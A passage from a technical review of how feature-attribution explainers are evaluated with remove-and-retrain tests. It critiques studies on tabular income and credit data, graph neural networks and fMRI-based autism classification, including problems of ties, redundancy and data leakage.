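| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.559 | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Sparse | 0.358 | 0.511 | 0.403 | 62% | 41% | 45% |
| Interaction | 0.230 | 0.466 | 0.432 | 63% | 50% | 53% |

On every task, AGOP-IxG has the highest correlation and puts the smallest share of its total score on noise columns. Of the other three methods, LIME has the highest correlation on the linear task and the lowest on the others, as might be expected because it fits a linear model. In the sparse and interaction tasks, LIME's noise share is only a little below the 75% and 70% that would result from scoring all 20 columns equally. SHAP does better than Integrated Gradients on every task.

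The correlations are low partly because the known importance scores contain ties. In the linear task, 15 columns have a known importance of exactly zero, and an explainer that gives them slightly different scores can't match those ties. Even if it ranked the other five columns perfectly and ahead of these 15, its correlation would be 0.76, so LIME's 0.696 is close to the practical limit.

More seriously, the key may not describe what the network uses. The network picks the class with the highest score, so only differences between the classes matter. If a column had the same weight for all three classes, it would count as important in the key even though it couldn't change the prediction. The networks for the sparse and interaction tasks also reached 100% accuracy on their training data, including labels that the random noise had changed. Fitting those changed labels requires learning something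 beyond the true rule, and a network may well use the noise columns to do it. A faithful explainer should then give those columns some credit, so a lower noise share isn't always better. This measure could make AGOP-IxG look better than it is, because its filter suppresses weak directions whether or not the network uses them for a particular row.

Katakam didn't run ROAR on these tasks, though the networks take only about a minute to train. Running it would have shown whether ROAR ranks the explainers in the same order as the key.

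### ROAR on income and credit data

The real tables are Adult Income, which labels 45,222 people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and Credit Default, which labels 30,000 credit card clients by whether they defaulted. Katakam gave the columns a fixed ranking by the average size of their scores over the training rows, or over only 500 rows for LIME, to save time. He removed the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the columns and measured the area under the accuracy curve, so a lower area is better.

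The curve covers removals from 0 to 50%, so a model that is always right has an area of 0.5. Doubling any area therefore gives the average accuracy. The last two rows of the table apply this to a network that loses no accuracy and to a rule that always guesses the more common class.

| Ranking | Adult Income | Credit Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
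| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| Original accuracy throughout | 0.4075 | 0.3870 |
| Always guessing the common class | 0.3761 | 0.3894 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first on Adult and fourth of five on Credit. The rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.5, but the differences between the methods' areas are small. The best and worst areas are 0.0065 apart on Adult and 0.0091 on Credit, or 1.3 and 1.8 percentage points of average accuracy. On Adult, Integrated Gradients leads gradient times input by only 0.0002.

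Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. But the study has no random control, so it can't show that any of them finds important features at all. Five methods, five removal levels, two datasets and four runs account for all 200 retrained networks he reports. Adding the control would have taken 40 more networks, or about an hour and a half on top of the seven hours the study used.

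The fixed ranking may also have made the methods' scores more similar. Hameed and colleagues tested their explainers with four baselines on five tabular datasets, without retraining. The average area between an explainer's curve and the curve for random removal ranged from 0.037 to 0.229 across baselines with per-sample rankings, but only from 0.087 to 0.112 with fixed rankings.

On Adult, the differences are larger than they first appear. Katakam describes the spread as about 1.7% of the area, but the area can't realistically fall to zero. According to *The Adult dataset*, documentation from the University of Toronto's Delve data archive, 75.22% of the people with complete records earn $50,000 or less. A retrained network should therefore stay at roughly 75% accuracy even if it has lost all useful information, which limits the area to a realistic range of 0.3761 to 0.4075. Integrated Gradients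 lowered the area by 43% of that range and AGOP-IxG by 22%.

It is less clear that the difference reflects faithfulness. After 5% to 10% of the columns were removed, the retrained networks were slightly more accurate than the original for every method except LIME, reaching up to 82.1% compared with 81.5%. Katakam attributes this to redundant columns, but redundancy can explain only why accuracy didn't fall, not why it rose. The rise is more likely due to overfitting, which fewer columns would reduce. If so, part of the area measures how much each ranking happens to help the network generalise. Park and colleagues found that ROAR tended to rate worse explainers higher on Adult, which is another reason for caution.

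### A credit model that loses to a constant guess

The Credit result has a more basic problem. The original network is 77.4% accurate, but always guessing that a client won't default is right 77.9% of the time, since 23,364 of the 30,000 clients are in the larger class in OpenML's *dataset_default_of_credit_card_clients* (2024), a copy of the table in a public repository. The data allows better models. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, trained on the same number of clients and reached 81.1% with logistic regression and 82.1% with a random forest.

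The Credit areas therefore can't be read in the usual way. If a ranking found every useful column and all of them were removed, a sensible retrained model would predict "no default" for everyone and reach 77.9% accuracy, which is higher than the original network's. If this happened at every removal level, the area would be about 0.389, higher than that of all five methods, so the perfect ranking would get the worst ROAR score. The accuracies below 77.9% can't come from lost information alone, since a model with no information can do better. They probably come from networks that overfit the remaining columns.

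A network with 77.4% accuracy may still have learned something, because accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much larger than the other. Datta and Prahallad tested a language model that was only 78.9% accurate but caught 47% of the defaulters, while guessing that nobody defaults catches none. Katakam's network might also be useful for finding defaulters. A ROAR test on this data should therefore use a measure that falls when the model gets worse at telling defaulters from other clients. One such measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing regardless of how common defaults are. Until someone repeats the test with a better model or measure, Integrated Gradients' fall from first to fourth is very weak evidence about the method.

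### Columns that belong together

One-hot encoding also adds redundancy to Adult by giving every possible answer its own yes/no column. Delve lists two values for sex and 41 for native country, so country accounts for about two fifths of the 104 columns in Katakam's version.

After ROAR removes m of the columns that encode a categorical variable, a retrained model can still identify every answer whose column remains, and anyone with none of those answers must have given one of the m removed ones. When m is 1, that identifies the answer exactly, so removing the first column from any categorical variable loses no information. The removal levels also become hard to interpret, because the top 5% of 104 columns is about five columns, which could be five separate variables or five of the 41 countries.

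The remedy is to add up the scores of a variable's encoded columns and remove those columns together, as Hameed and colleagues do. Grouped this way, Adult has 14 variables, few enough to remove one at a time. If the analyst also wants to ignore signs, it matters whether this is done before or after adding. For two columns that score 0.3 and −0.2, adding first gives 0.1, while taking absolute values first gives 0.5 and favours variables with many columns.

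For SHAP, adding the scores isn't strictly correct. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it "a common misconception" that the sum gives the Shapley value of the original variable. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) explains that encoding changes the number of players in the game, which affects the scores of all the variables.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for people who are over 40, have "female" set to 1 and have "male" set to 0, and outputs 0 for everyone else. The row to explain is a woman of 50, and the baseline is a man of 30. The output changes from 0 to 1 only when all three columns are set to the woman's values, so each column gets a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding the values for the two sex columns gives sex 2/3, compared with 1/3 for age. If sex is treated as a single feature, sex and age each get 1/2. Encoding sex as two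 columns therefore ranks it above age, although the output depends equally on both.

*groupShapley* (2021) solves this by treating all of a variable's encoded columns as a single player. This leaves far fewer combinations to evaluate and avoids impossible rows in which someone is both male and female. Integrated Gradients has no players, so its scores can simply be added within a group.

The fill value needs less care. Hameed and colleagues replace a removed categorical feature with its most common value, so the input is still a valid category when the test queries the original model. With retraining and a fixed ranking, as in Katakam's study, the fill value hardly matters because a removed column has the same value in every row.

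Grouping is harder when the redundancy comes from the data itself. Credit has 23 columns, and 18 of them are monthly figures: six repayment codes, six bill amounts and six payments. Datta and Prahallad found that a language model distinguished defaulters about as well with the eight columns a random forest ranked highest as with all 23 (areas under the ROC curve of 0.723 and 0.719, respectively), so the other 15 apparently added very little. An analyst could treat each monthly series as one unit, leaving eight units in the table, but then the test couldn't show whether an explainer had picked the right month.

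## Do explainers keep their ranks across graph datasets?

A graph contains explicit links between its parts, whereas in a table the analyst has to work out which columns depend on each other. The parts are called nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and the links are called edges, such as chemical bonds. Nodes can also have features, such as the type of atom. A graph neural network (GNN) works by message passing. In each layer, every node collects messages from its neighbours and uses them to update its own list of numbers. After three layers, these numbers depend on everything within three edges of the node. The network then classifies individual nodes, or pools all the nodes to classify the whole graph.

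GNN explainers can score nodes, edges or node features. The best known is GNNExplainer, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights so that the GNN still makes the same prediction while the total weight stays small. It can weight node features in the same way. PGExplainer trains a separate network to produce edge weights for many graphs. SubgraphX searches for a connected part of the graph with a high Shapley value. Researchers also apply image methods such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM to graphs. Grad-CAM combines the activations in one of the network's layers with their gradients.

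### What it means to remove part of a graph

Blanking a node feature is much like blanking a cell in a table, because the edges stay the same. Removing an edge is more ambiguous. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge from silencing the message it carries.

Suppose a node receives the messages 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours and averages them, which gives 6. If a test deletes the first two edges, one neighbour is left and the average is 9. If the test sets the first two messages to zero, the node keeps three neighbours and the average is 3. GIN, a common type of GNN, adds messages, so the two kinds of removal are equivalent and both give 9. They differ for GCN, which scales messages by the number of neighbours, and for GATv2, which weights neighbours by attention.

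Setting an edge's weight to zero sounds like silencing it, but the message may still get through. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, use one type of layer in which the message is the neighbour's list of numbers plus a term that depends on the edge weight. With a weight of zero, the neighbour's numbers still arrive. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, they removed 90% of the edges, starting with the ones known to matter. Accuracy fell by 10% with zero weights and by 28% with deletion. (Elsewhere they give the second figure as 18 points, which is still a larger fall.)

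Deleting edges has a flaw too, because a network can still use the features of nodes that have lost all their edges. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, retrained networks on graphs with very few edges left. When they removed the isolated nodes, accuracy fell from 65% to 17% on one biochemical dataset and from 85% to 65% on another. They report the 17% for MUTAG, which has two classes, but the dataset names are probably swapped, since guessing would get 17% on ENZYME, which has six. Either way, much of the accuracy came from the isolated nodes rather than the edges under test, so they delete those nodes as well.

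### Keeping ten words of a citation network

*ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) appears to have been the first paper to test GNN explainers by retraining. It used Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. The task is to assign each paper to one of seven topics, using 1,433 features that describe its words.

They call their test ROAR, but it is a keep-and-retrain test with a fixed ranking. They summed each word's scores over all the training papers, kept the same top words for every paper, and retrained a GCN. They left all the citation links in place, so the test is close to one on tabular data and can't show whether an explainer ranks edges well.

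With all 1,433 features, the network was 79% accurate. With only the ten ranked highest by Zorro, Funke and colleagues' own explainer, it was 72% accurate, and with 100 it was within one percentage point of its full accuracy. GNNExplainer did worse than the gradient methods. Funke and colleagues suggest that this is because its scores were too spread out, and their figures support this. They measure spread by entropy, which for this dataset can be at most ln 1,433, or 7.27. GNNExplainer's entropy was 7.27 on all four types of network they tested, so it gave nearly every feature the same score, and a ranking based on such small differences may be close to arbitrary.

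Without retraining, the order on the same dataset and network was reversed. GNNExplainer's explanations preserved the GCN's prediction for 89% of papers, compared with 26% for the plain gradient. A mask that keeps a little of every input may well preserve a prediction, but it doesn't help much in choosing ten words.

### GInX-Eval and the trouble with random removal

GInX-Eval ranks edges separately for each graph. At each removal level t, it deletes the top-ranked fraction t of the edges from the training and test graphs, fine-tunes the explained network on the altered training graphs, and measures the error on the altered test graphs:

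GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy(t)

A higher score means the deleted edges were more informative. A second score, EdgeRank, multiplies the rise in error at each step by 1 − t and adds up the results, so it is higher for rankings that put the most informative edges first.

Amara and colleagues checked the method on BA-HouseGrid, a set of 2,000 artificial graphs. Each has a random base of 80 nodes with two to five small patterns, or motifs, attached. In each graph the motifs are either all houses or all grids, and the network has to tell which kind it contains. When they removed the known motif edges first, accuracy fell sharply after 10% of the edges were gone, which makes sense because the motifs account for only about 6.5% of the edges. When they removed the motif edges last, accuracy didn't fall. Without fine-tuning it fell in both cases, much as it did in the ROAR study's experiment with 16 features.

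The check is less reassuring on the other datasets because, on all of them except Benzene, where the task is to detect a benzene ring, random removal hurt accuracy about as much as removing the known important edges. Amara and colleagues explain that a random selection includes some motif edges, and losing a few is enough to destroy the motif. For example, each graph in the BA-2Motifs dataset contains either a five-node cycle or a five-node house. Deleting 30% of the edges at random leaves all five edges of a cycle intact only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Scattered removal is therefore a strong control when the label depends on an unbroken pattern, unlike with photographs, where Song and colleagues found it weak.

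Another problem with BA-2Motifs is that one motif contains the other. The house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so deleting that edge leaves a cycle. Suppose an explainer ranks this edge first in every house and one of the cycle's edges first in every cycle. After one deletion per graph, the houses have become cycles and the original cycles are broken. A retrained network could still tell the classes apart, and the explainer would get no credit for finding edges that matter. Amara and colleagues chose houses and grids for their own dataset because neither contains the other.

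Some explainers score only a few edges and leave the rest tied at zero, so a test that removes more than those few picks the others at random. Amara and colleagues therefore compare explainers after removing 10% to 30% of the edges, depending on the dataset. At these levels, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and other gradient methods had the lowest scores on every dataset except Benzene. GNNExplainer was among the best, and Amara and colleagues recommend it. But they describe its performance as competitive with both the random and the true ranking, which is weak support because those two are so similar.

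Removing edges at random also lowered accuracy only slightly on real molecules. On MUTAG, the fine-tuned network was still about 85% accurate with half the edges removed, compared with 91% on the intact graphs.

### Retraining on the most and least important edges

Rezaei and colleagues train new networks from random weights in two tests. The first test trains on the most important edges in each graph, and the second trains on the least important ones. Accuracy should be high in the first test and low in the second if the explainer is good. They compared GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, Grad-CAM and a random ranking on five datasets, using GCN and GIN.

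Unlike ROAR, both tests measure accuracy on the original graphs. Rezaei and colleagues want to test every network on the same data, and they worry that deletion can create patterns that reveal the class. However, training on fragments and testing on whole graphs brings back distribution shift. They therefore draw conclusions only when the new network does well, since it must have learned something useful from the edges it was trained on. Poor accuracy could result from uninformative edges or from something else, such as the shift.

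GNNExplainer did about as well as the random ranking in most of the experiments. By the paper's rule, its poor results on the edges it ranked highest are only weak evidence against it. Networks trained on the edges it ranked lowest often did well, which is stronger evidence because it shows that GNNExplainer missed edges that predict the label.

The other methods' results changed with the data and the network. On BA-2Motifs with a GCN, PGExplainer found both the cycle and the house, while Grad-CAM found only one of them. One motif was enough for high accuracy in the first test, because a network can use it alone to separate the two classes. But Grad-CAM left the other motif among the "unimportant" edges, so accuracy was high in the second test too. With a GIN, the two methods' results were reversed. When Rezaei and colleagues added a third class of graphs with triangles, PGExplainer did no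 better than random, even with the GCN.

Rankings also changed with the number of edges kept. SubgraphX runs a new search for each size, so the subgraph it picks at 30% of edges may not be part of the one it picks at 70%. This makes its accuracy curves jump.

A result from Rezaei and colleagues supports the objection that retraining tests the new model. They trained a new GIN and a new GCN on the edges that Grad-CAM had selected for a GIN. With 30% of the edges, the GCN was much more accurate than the new GIN. Both networks used the same explanations, so the difference came from the retrained network.

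They conclude that retraining can't serve as a general benchmark and recommend it only for comparing explainers on a particular dataset, network and number of edges.

### Where the two studies disagree

| | Amara and colleagues | Rezaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New training starts from | The explained network's weights | Random weights |
| Test graphs | Altered | Original |
| Networks | GIN and GAT | GCN and GIN |
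| GNNExplainer | Similar to random and to the true ranking | Similar to random |
| Grad-CAM | Mostly worse than random | Fairly stable, and good on BA-2Motifs with GIN |

Both studies found GNNExplainer similar to a random ranking. Amara and colleagues count this in its favour because the gradient methods did worse and the true ranking did little better, while Rezaei and colleagues count it as a failure. If the true ranking barely beats a random one on a test, a score close to both is little evidence of an explainer's quality, so Amara and colleagues' result is a weak reason to recommend GNNExplainer.

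The disagreement about Grad-CAM is more substantial and can't be settled from the published results. The studies differ in their starting weights and test graphs, and they share few datasets. Even the dataset called "MUTAG" has 2,951 molecules in one study and 188 in the other. A useful next step would be to run both procedures on BA-2Motifs with the same trained GIN, changing one design choice at a time. Until then, the narrower conclusion of Rezaei and colleagues is safer.

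### Completing the graph instead of retraining

In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoid distribution shift without training a new classifier. They keep the 15% or 20% of edges that an explainer ranks highest and use a generative model to build plausible complete graphs around them. The original network classifies these graphs, and the explainer's score is based on the average probability of the predicted class. This is the graph version of filling in a table's missing columns with values that fit the known ones.

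One example shows why completion may be needed. A network correctly classified a graph as containing a house. Given the house alone, it assigned that class a probability of only 0.21, but given a less informative fragment, it assigned 0.70.

They tested six explainers on three datasets: artificial trees with one of three motifs attached (TR3), handwritten digits converted to graphs, and sentences from film reviews. The table shows how their method ranked the explainers.

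| Explainer | TR3 | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (SA) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GNNExplainer | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Screener | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| PGM-Explainer | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| CXPlain | 6 | 5 | 3 |

GNNExplainer comes first on digits and last on reviews. The correlation calculated from these ranks is 0.71 between TR3 and digits, but near zero between reviews and either of them (−0.03 with TR3 and −0.14 with digits). Rankings can therefore change between datasets even without retraining. The cause could be the data or the network, since Wu and colleagues used a different type of network for each dataset.

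They also compared their rankings with a reference. For TR3 and digits, the reference was how well the selected edges matched the motif or the digit, and for reviews it was the judgement of 70 volunteers. Completing the graphs raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.01 to 0.94 on TR3, from −0.14 to 0.94 on digits, and from 0.66 to 0.71 on reviews.

The first two gains are large, but the scores behind the digit ranking range only from 10.8% to 12.3%. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the completed graphs preserved very little of the original prediction. The references also measure plausibility more than faithfulness, which Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge by saying that the network may not base its decisions on the motif. Their method addresses a better question than plain removal does, but its results depend on a generative model that they admit is limited.

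### Rankings from 2026

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers without retraining, on ten tasks where GCN and GAT networks predicted properties of single nodes or edges rather than whole graphs. Their faithfulness score, pertinence, is the share of removal steps at which removal in the explainer's order has lowered the network's output more than removal in random order. A score of about 0.5 means no better than random, although ties count as failures and can lower the score. To remove node features, they replaced the values with those from another example.

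| Task | GNNExplainer, edges | Integrated Gradients, edges | GNNExplainer, features | Integrated Gradients, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Predicting a number for nodes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Classifying edges | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a number for edges | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

GNNExplainer performs close to random on edges, as it did for Rezaei and colleagues. The two studies have such different designs that it is hard to attribute this result to retraining. GNNExplainer does much better on node features, especially in classification. Its poor results in the Zorro study, which also used Cora, may not contradict this, because Funke and colleagues merged the scores into one list of words for all papers, whereas Nerini and colleagues tested each explanation separately.

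Integrated Gradients does well throughout Nerini and colleagues' tests, although Amara and colleagues found it worse than random. Both results could be correct. Nerini and colleagues test the trained network as it is, while Amara and colleagues' GInX-Eval trains it further, so the network can learn to rely on redundant edges instead of the removed ones. The difference in tasks may also contribute.

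Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, go further towards testing the data. They train new networks while penalising reliance on nodes that an explainer marks as irrelevant, then test them on a different kind of graph, such as heavier molecules than those in training. The explainer's score is the percentage improvement over an ordinary network, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 66% would score 10%. They trained 11,200 models this way. Explanations score well when they identify real causes of the label, so an explainer that faithfully revealed the original network's reliance on a misleading shortcut would score badly.

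Di Mauro and colleagues found that the way edges are removed can affect how well an explainer scores. They built two versions of Integrated Gradients, one based on deleting edges and one on silencing messages, and tested both on 11 combinations of dataset and network. In nine of them, each version did better under the kind of removal it was built for. The common software version of GNNExplainer works by weakening messages, while retraining tests usually delete edges, so this mismatch could lower its scores. But the mismatch can't be the main reason for GNNExplainer's poor results, because the two kinds of removal are equivalent for GIN, and Rezaei and colleagues found GNNExplainer close to random on GIN too.

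GNNExplainer may also fail to give a stable ranking. It starts from random weights, and Di Mauro and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same graph often produced only weakly correlated rankings. Nerini and colleagues report a stability of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1 for its edge scores. Both findings can be true because Nerini and colleagues' measure compares the sizes of the scores, not their order. If one run scores two edges 0.50 and 0.52 and the next scores them 0.52 and 0.50, the stability is 0.98 even though the ranking has reversed. Removal tests use only the ranking, so a researcher who runs GNNExplainer once per graph may be measuring the effect of its random starting weights.

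## Can the test pick a method for brain-imaging data?

Researchers often treat the brain as a graph, with regions as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. Many then flatten this graph into a row of a table, so a removal test only has to blank columns. The data usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen across the brain every few seconds as an indirect sign of neural activity. In a resting-state scan, the person lies still without a task.

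To build the table, researchers divide the brain into regions and average the signal within each one to get one time series per region. The functional connectivity between two regions is the correlation between their time series. It is close to 1 if their activity rises and falls together, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. An atlas with 116 regions has 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 pairs, so each person becomes a row of 6,670 numbers.

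These columns constrain each other. If regions A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C can't be below 0.62. A retrained model can therefore partly reconstruct a missing connection from the others. A test that sets only the connection between A and C to zero creates a combination that no scan could produce.

### The autism benchmark

*Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the main retraining test on brain-imaging data. The test used ABIDE I, a public collection of resting-state scans from 17 sites in five countries. Excluding scans with too much head movement left 884 people aged 7 to 64, of whom 408 had an autism diagnosis.

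With 6,670 columns and only 884 rows, a network can easily overfit. Vidya and colleagues therefore cut the columns to 1,000 by recursive feature elimination, using a linear classifier trained to predict the diagnosis. They fed the remaining columns into an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. It compressed the 1,000 numbers to 500 and then to 100. They then added a classifier on top and trained the whole network on the diagnoses.

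Each scan came in four versions, produced by different preprocessing software. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each fifth of the people in turn, accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 98.2%. Vidya and colleagues dropped the version with the lowest accuracy from their analysis of brain regions.

Vidya and colleagues compared seven attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Guided Backprop, DeepLift, DeepLiftShap and GradientShap. Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLift compares the network's output with its output for a baseline, but it passes the difference back through the network layer by layer instead of averaging gradients along a path. DeepLiftShap combines DeepLift with ideas from SHAP, and GradientShap does the same with gradients. For remove-and-retrain (ROAR), they set the top-ranked connections to zero at 13 levels from 1% to 99% and trained the network from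 scratch each time.

Accuracy fell most steeply with Integrated Gradients. Three methods based on DeepLift or Shapley-style gradients gave similar curves, while LIME did little better than a random ranking. Vidya and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients to look for the brain regions that matter most in autism.

Each connection joins two regions, so Vidya, Gupta and colleagues needed a way to turn connection scores into region scores. In *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (2024), an earlier version of the study, they scored each region by multiplying the number of times it appeared among the top connections by its highest weight. They listed the top 12 regions for each of the three remaining preprocessing versions. Four regions, all of which process vision, appear in all three lists. The table shows their ranks.

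| Region | CCS version | CPAC version | DPARSF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left calcarine sulcus | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Right calcarine sulcus | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Right cuneus | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Right superior occipital gyrus | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Three random lists of 12 regions out of 116 would share only about 0.13 regions on average, so this agreement isn't luck. But the lists come from the same scans of the same people with the same diagnoses, so anything odd about this group could appear in all three. The column selection also affects the region scores. Each region has 115 connections in the full data but only about 17 on average among the 1,000 that remain, and a region with more remaining connections has more chances to appear at the top.

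### Did the test diagnoses influence the choice of columns?

Vidya and colleagues describe the cut to 1,000 columns before the cross-validation, and they don't state whether they repeated the cut within each fold. If they made the cut once on all 884 people, the diagnoses of the people in each test set helped to choose the columns, which is a form of data leakage.

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) measures how much such leakage can distort results. The researchers predicted age, a reasoning score and attention problems from the best 5% of functional connections. They chose these connections using only the training data for one set of models, and using the training and test data together for another. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values in a sample of about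 400 to 600 young people.

| Predicted trait | Selection on training data only | Selection on all data |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Leakage inflated measured performance most when the scans held the least information about what was being predicted. For example, they contained almost no usable information about attention problems, but leaky selection made the prediction look moderately good. Leakage had the smallest effect in the largest dataset, which included almost 8,000 people.

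If columns are chosen using everyone's diagnoses, even random data can give high accuracy. Suppose that all 6,670 columns were independent random numbers unrelated to autism. Among 884 people, each column would still correlate slightly with the diagnosis by chance, typically at about 0.03, and the 1,000 strongest correlations would average about 0.06. Each of these 1,000 columns is almost useless alone, but a rule that adds them all up, each with the sign of its correlation, would classify about 98% of people correctly. It would do this even for people left out of training, because their diagnoses helped to choose the columns.

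That isn't an estimate for the autism study, because real connections overlap a great deal, so adding them up cancels less noise, and because recursive elimination doesn't pick columns one by one. Still, it means that 98.2% accuracy is no evidence against leakage.

Other results on the same data make the question more pressing. Vidya and colleagues note that deep networks trained directly on all the connections had reached at most 66.8% accuracy. *MADE-for-ASD* (2024), which combines several brain atlases, reached 75.2% on all of ABIDE I but 96.4% on one subset. Strict exclusion of head movement might explain some of the gap, but Vidya and colleagues' network was 91% accurate even without that exclusion.

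They looked for overfitting by checking that the loss on validation data fell along with the loss on training data. That check can't detect leaky selection, because the validation diagnoses would also have influenced which columns were selected. A better check is to shuffle the diagnoses and rerun everything, including the selection. Without leakage, accuracy should then be close to 50%. The original training, cross-validation and ROAR analysis took about two hours on a desktop computer, so this check wouldn't take long.

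Differences between scanning sites are a less likely explanation. Some sites scanned more autistic people than controls, so a network could improve its accuracy by recognising which site a scan came from. But always guessing the more common group at each site would be right for only 499 of the 884 people (56.4%), compared with 53.8% for guessing "control" every time.

Leakage would do less harm to the comparison of attribution methods than to the list of regions. If the network relies on columns that predict the diagnosis only by chance, a faithful explainer should still rank them highly, and it would score well on ROAR for this. But the list of regions would partly reflect chance patterns in these 884 people. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the coefficients of models with leaky and correct selection and found median correlations of 0.39 to 0.72 across datasets and traits.

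### Choices that could change the ranking

The published description of the ROAR test omits several other details, including whether Vidya and colleagues removed the same connections from everyone or a different set from each person. If the sets differed, which connections were missing could reveal the diagnosis. They replaced the removed connections with zero because zero means that two regions are unrelated, but a zero stands out where the correlation is typically 0.5.

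It is also unclear whether they ranked connections by signed score or by absolute value. If Integrated Gradients explains the probabilities of the two classes, a connection's score for autism is the negative of its score for control, so a signed ranking for autism would put the connections that most support control last.

If Integrated Gradients and DeepLift used a baseline of zero, that baseline matched the fill value, which may have favoured these methods. Average connectivity would be a useful second fill value.

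The number of retraining runs matters most for ranking the top methods. Vidya and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR is sensitive to variation between runs, but they don't report how many times they retrained at each level. When accuracy is near 75%, testing 884 people gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, before counting any variation from training. The four leading methods had similar curves, so there is only weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is better than DeepLift. Their lead over LIME is more convincing.

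### Why did LIME do badly?

Vidya and colleagues contrast their results with the original ROAR study, saying that LIME did well there and Integrated Gradients did badly. They are right about Integrated Gradients, but Hooker and colleagues didn't test LIME, so LIME's poor result on one dataset doesn't contradict the original study. The 2024 version of the autism study drew the contrast only for Integrated Gradients.

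Their explanation is that functional connectivity reflects the whole brain network, and LIME disrupts it by changing individual connections. This has some merit. Integrated Gradients can move from a person's scan towards a baseline of zero, which shrinks all the correlations in proportion and still leaves a possible set of correlations. Changing connections separately can break the limits they place on each other, as in the example with regions A, B and C. This holds only roughly, because the network's inputs are transformed correlations. But Vidya and colleagues didn't test the explanation, and they discuss only LIME's result, although SHAP also alters inputs and would have been a natural comparison.

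A more mundane explanation is that LIME made too few altered copies of each scan. It fits one coefficient for each connection plus a constant, or 1,001 numbers. The benchmark *AGOP-IxG* used 1,000 copies per row, which is ample for a table of 20 columns but one too few to determine the coefficients here. If the network were perfectly linear and LIME made 100 random copies, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit them exactly. The set with the smallest coefficients would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the correct scores. With 500 copies, the correlation would be about 0.7. Vidya and colleagues don't report how many copies they used.

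LIME's settings could also have caused ties. Users often limit each explanation to a few features to make it readable. If LIME returned ten connections per person, the other 990 would tie at zero, and the order of removal after the first 1% would be random. We would then expect a result close to the random control.

Running LIME with more copies would help distinguish between these explanations. If LIME fails because it uses too few copies, raising the number from 500 to 5,000 and then 50,000 should move its curve away from the random one and make two runs on the same person agree more. If it fails because it breaks up the brain's network, more copies won't help much. Until someone tries this, the benchmark is evidence against LIME as Vidya and colleagues ran it, but not necessarily against perturbation methods for brain data.

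### Keeping 5% of a scan

In *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) had already applied a retraining test, which they call retain and retrain, to fMRI data. They wanted to explain models that take the time series as input, rather than correlations computed from them. Each scan consisted of the activity of 53 brain networks over time. They trained separate models to recognise autism (569 people), schizophrenia (311) and Alzheimer's disease (372), and used Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, to score every brain network at every time point.

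They then kept the 5% of values with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. They computed functional connectivity from the remaining values and used it to train a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier, to tell patients from controls. For all three disorders, the SVM did better with these values than with a random 5%, even when the explained model had learned from only 15 people per group.

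An SVM trained on correlations can show whether the selected parts of the scan contain information about the disorder, but not how a recurrent network processes time series. The test therefore suits researchers who want to learn about the brain.

However, the random control is very weak. A correlation between two brain networks can only be computed from time points where both have values. If a test keeps a random 5% of each network's values, both have values at only 0.25% of time points, which is an average of half a time point per pair in a scan with 200. The resulting correlations carry almost no information. Attribution scores, by contrast, may cluster in time, and Rahman and colleagues found that they did for patients with schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. Clustering alone would preserve more of the connectivity, whether or not the model had found the right time points. Rahman and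 colleagues attribute the SVM's improvement with larger random samples to better estimates of connectivity. As with EEG recordings, a fairer control would be each person's real attribution map, shifted by a random amount of time.

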